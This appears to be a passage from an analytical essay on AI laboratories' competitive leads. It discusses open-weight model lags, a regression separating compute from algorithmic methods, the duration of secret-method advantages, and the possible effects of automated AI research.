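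A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models if its own next model takes the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and its o1 led for the next 98, so OpenAI was first for at least 194 days in a row. However, Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Which model leads also depends on the skill being measured. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, 167 to 164.

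Another way to measure leads is to compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when no model was clearly better than it. The average gap was four months, or six months if the open-weight model had to score higher and scores too close to call didn't count.

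Other comparisons give similar lags. The UK AI Security Institute puts open models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

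All these figures measure performance, whatever its cause. A rival can shorten its lag by having the same idea as the leader, but also by buying more chips, stealing a method or training on the leader's outputs. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory makes an advance and sells it to users, then other laboratories work out what it did and copy it. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, an early success at long autonomous tasks. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catching-up time halves with each new kind of model. But open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is of the same generation as Opus 4.5, and three generations are too few to establish a trend. The times also measure only how fast rivals can follow a success they have seen.

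The true gaps are probably somewhat longer than those measured from public tests and releases. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train for the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

A lead can also seem to vanish when it is judged by measures that cover different skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) takes this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink, but the benchmarks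 covered skills other than hacking, so Amodei may still have been right.

### Separating methods from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the causes of good performance. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's developer, release date, training compute and score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

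ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, where y is the model's score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing. β₀ is a constant and c is the model's training compute. The term δ is the same for all models from one period, so it captures methods that the whole field has. The term ν is the same for all models from one company and captures whatever makes them consistently better or worse than expected from their compute. The remainder, ε, is specific to the model.

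Mertens and colleagues estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.79, or about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. They converted the other terms into the amount of extra compute that would have the same effect. For example, δ, which measures the gain from shared progress, was 0.69 higher in the last period than in the first. A developer in early 2023 would thus have needed 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score.

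Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times the compute, which by itself would have raised the log-odds by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of company 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did 1.3 worse than these three terms predict.

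Methods mattered more for small models. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific advantages contributing about equally. The most efficient company needed about 1/61 of the compute that small developers used for the same score. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for company and period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A company presumably knows its own methods, so most of the variation within companies must come from something else, such as specialised training, failed experiments or luck. An outsider therefore can't conclude from an unusually efficient model that its developer has a lasting secret.

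Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest company advantages, and distillation probably explains a good deal of them. Microsoft trained its best-known small models, the Phi series, largely on text generated by other models. The equation includes only the compute used for the small model, not for its teacher, so a well-distilled model looks very efficient.

The finding about compute explains why GPT-4.5 beat a model from a year and a half earlier, but a lead is a gap between laboratories at the same time. Two rivals with equal compute could still be far apart because one had better methods.

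The company terms are more useful for that comparison, but they are very imprecise, especially for Meta. In the regression on all 809 models, OpenAI is estimated to be about 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic, 2.2 times as efficient as Meta and 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek. A second regression, on 61 large models from major developers, puts these ratios at 1.8, 31 and 4.2. The compute figures are also uncertain, because OpenAI and other closed laboratories do not publish theirs and Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates. Even if the estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, compute would still account for the largest share, 2.1 of the 2.5. Leaving out the models with outside estimates did not change the main result either.

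A more serious problem is that the equation has no term for a recent secret. The company term is constant over the whole period and includes good data and engineering as well as ideas. If a company has a new idea in 2024, the benefit goes mostly into ε, along with luck and specialisation. If rivals then find or copy the idea, it counts as shared progress, even if the first company had it to itself for eight months. The equation would therefore miss the kind of lead that independent discovery is supposed to end.

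Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they could not measure the compute these models use while answering. Reasoning was probably the most valuable new method of the period. When Mertens and colleagues included the ten models, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models existed.

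### What a secret is worth in years

Another way to judge a secret method is by how long the field's general progress would take to produce the same gain. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, a secret that improves performance as much as M times the compute would is equivalent to ln M / ln g years of progress. Secret methods equivalent to ten times the compute therefore equal about 2.1 years of shared progress if g is 3, and about 1.3 years if g is 6.

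Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x from the falling price of running open models. Amodei guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The 7.5-fold gain in Mertens and colleagues' data is about 3.5x a year, although none of it came after the middle period.

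Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6x from its main statistical model. It also compares individual models that reached the same ability with less compute. This gives a median of about 10x, but the estimates range from 2x to 400x, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a similar method and gets 60x. Anson Ho reviewed most of this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess was about 10x, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. The lower estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as reasoning, so 3x is probably too low for recent years.

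Rivals also get more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The last column of the table combines this growth with gains from better methods.

| Improvement in methods per year | Time for methods alone to improve tenfold | Time if compute also grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (low end of Ho's range) | 3.3 years | 12 months |
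| 3x (*The Price of Progress*) | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| 6x (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 1.3 years | 8 months |
| 10x (Ho's best guess) | 1 year | 7 months |
| 60x (MIRI) | 7 months | 5 months |

The table shows how long a rival would need to reach the leader's present performance without learning its secrets. The leader would still be ahead at that point, because it also benefits from public progress and new chips. Its lead in months would stay the same until rivals found the secret methods or equally good ones. The conversion also assumes that performance depends only on the product of compute and efficiency, so it does not apply if a secret method makes possible something that no amount of compute could achieve without it.

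The last column also gives the lag of a rival that knows all the leader's methods but has only a tenth of its compute, which should be about seven to ten months at rates between 3x and 10x. Many companies that make open-weight models are in roughly this position. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about a tenth of the compute used for o1.

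Yet open models were only four to six months behind in early 2026. Their smaller supply of compute would predict a longer lag, even if they had all the leaders' methods, so these figures show no sign that the closed laboratories' released models have a large advantage from secret methods. The calculation is rough, and followers may owe some of their performance to the leaders' models. Ho thinks that training on a stronger model's outputs could cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Without that help, and without training for public tests, followers might be much further behind, and secret methods could explain part of that larger gap.

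### Few large ideas or many small ones

How long a lead lasts also depends on whether it comes from a few large insights or many small ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how intelligence works might take one project far beyond the others. He cited human evolution as evidence. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same structure, yet humans can do vastly more.

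Hanson thought that AI would improve like most technologies, through many small innovations made by different people. He thought a capable system would also need a vast amount of detailed knowledge, which no single insight could supply. One project might be a little ahead, but it would depend on the rest of the economy for most of its tools and ideas, so it was unlikely to improve faster than everyone else combined.

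Research on efficiency gains in language models gives Yudkowsky some support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers. The second was the discovery, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Both improve efficiency more as compute grows. In one comparison, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM when each used 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient when each used thirty times as many.

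The experiments used at most 10^18 calculations, and the conclusion depends on extending the results to models that use 100,000 times more. They also provide little evidence about data, which Ho thinks may explain most of the recent progress. Developers now filter, rewrite and generate training text, and pay for large collections of practice tasks. This looks more like Hanson's picture of many small improvements, and it makes it harder to tell how much of the progress comes from insight. A rival could read and use a method for filtering text, but a billion dollars' worth of practice tasks is more like capital equipment than an idea.

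Neither view settles how long a secret lead would last. Suppose that a leader's methods are worth ten times the compute, and that a rival finds any given insight at a rate of λ = 0.5 per year, an average wait of two years. If the whole advantage comes from one insight, then after two years there is a 63% chance that the advantage is gone and a 37% chance that it is still tenfold. If it comes from ten equal insights, each worth 1.26 times the compute, then after two years the rival will typically have found about six, leaving the leader with an advantage of a little over twofold. A lead built on many small insights therefore shrinks more gradually and predictably than one built on a single large insight.

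In practice λ would probably differ between the two cases. Large, obviously valuable problems attract more searchers, as they do in structural biology, and rivals can infer from a product based on a large insight that there is something to find. Small improvements are easier to hide. Hanson's view could therefore favour a secretive leader more than it seems to, because a rival might have to find hundreds of minor tricks that nobody outside the laboratory knows about. But the rival would not need the same tricks, only small improvements that add up to the same gain.

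We can't learn from transformers or Chinchilla scaling how long a large insight can stay secret, because rivals had no need to rediscover either. Google researchers published the first in 2017, and Google's subsidiary DeepMind published the second in 2022. Mertens and colleagues' method would also count much of the benefit of these insights as a benefit of compute. Their equation uses the same return on extra compute for every model, and that return is high partly because everyone now uses transformers.

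### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that secret methods could give a lasting lead. In Situational Awareness (2024), he argued that algorithmic advances probably account for at least half of AI progress. He thought that Western laboratories had made all the key breakthroughs of recent years and were then developing the ones that would lead to human-level AI. Within a few years, he thought, their advantage in methods might equal having a cluster of chips ten or even a hundred times larger. If a rival closed that gap at 3x a year, the lead would last two to four years, and at 10x a year it would last one to two.

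Aschenbrenner did not expect the United States to keep this lead. He thought the laboratories' security was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, and that China might also build more power stations and data centres. He proposed locking down the laboratories. This would be enough if China could get the methods only by theft, but he said little about Chinese researchers finding them independently.

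The advantage he predicted has not shown up in released models. At the rates used above, a country with a tenth of the compute and methods a tenth as efficient would be 14 to 20 months behind, but Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months. China has not caught up by building more computing capacity, either. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 report estimating that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

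This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would match American methods if security stayed weak, because leakage and independent discovery would both produce a short lag. The replication of o1 looks at least partly independent, but Ho reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. The lag may also grow. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The laboratories may have stronger methods in unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

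### When AI does the research

Compute also helps laboratories find insights, so the two explanations for a lead overlap. According to Ho, AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments, and many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. He doubts that companies with little compute can innovate faster than the leaders, because most notable recent innovations, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of it. Rivals that received a full description of such a leader's methods would catch up for a while, but the leader would still find new ones faster.

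Automated research would make this connection much closer, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its chips. The leader's stock of exclusive insights settles at r/λ, where r is the leader's rate of discovery and λ is the rate at which a rival matches each insight. The stock therefore stays the same if AI speeds up everyone's research equally, and grows if AI speeds up only the leader's.

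The most likely case is between these two, with rivals getting similar research AI some months later. Suppose the leader starts with r = 5 and λ = 0.5, which gives it ten exclusive insights. Its research then becomes ten times faster, and its rival's does too six months later. In those six months, the leader's stock of exclusive insights rises from ten to about 30. Once the rival also speeds up, the stock falls to fewer than 12 within another six months. The leader therefore has a large but brief advantage, and its importance depends on what the leader can do with 20 extra insights in a few months. It might use them to build a better research AI, in which case r would rise again before the rival had caught up.

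The leader's head start could be longer than the public lags, because a company can use a new model for its own research before customers or rivals have access to it. OpenAI, for example, produced its batch of mathematical proofs with a model that the public could not use. But once a laboratory sells its model, rivals can use it for their research, which raises λ.

There is little public evidence so far of how much AI has raised r anywhere. Epoch AI found that, among contributors to the code of OpenAI's Codex, the share of working days on which a contributor completed a very large piece of work rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% in the same quarter of 2026. This finding measures programming rather than ideas, and it covers only one product.

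More automated researchers may not bring proportionally more insights. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of them could be limited by how well they can divide a problem, coordinate and combine their results. Ho makes a related point about compute. If the most valuable methods work only in large models, researchers have to train large models to find and use them, however fast they think. Both limits would reduce the gain from running more copies of a model. They would also slow the leader's rivals, so they make large swings in the lead less likely but don't show who would be ahead.

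λ would then depend partly on whether different companies' models have the same ideas. Models that learned from much the same public text might try the same approaches, and rivals would quickly find any insight that comes easily to such models. The models might also all overlook the same things, so an insight that a leader got from an unusual experiment or a gifted employee could give it a longer lead. Copies of GPT-6 Astra found different proofs of the same Erdős conjecture, which is weak evidence that models are less predictable than this. But all the copies reached the same result, and the result is what would matter to a competitor.
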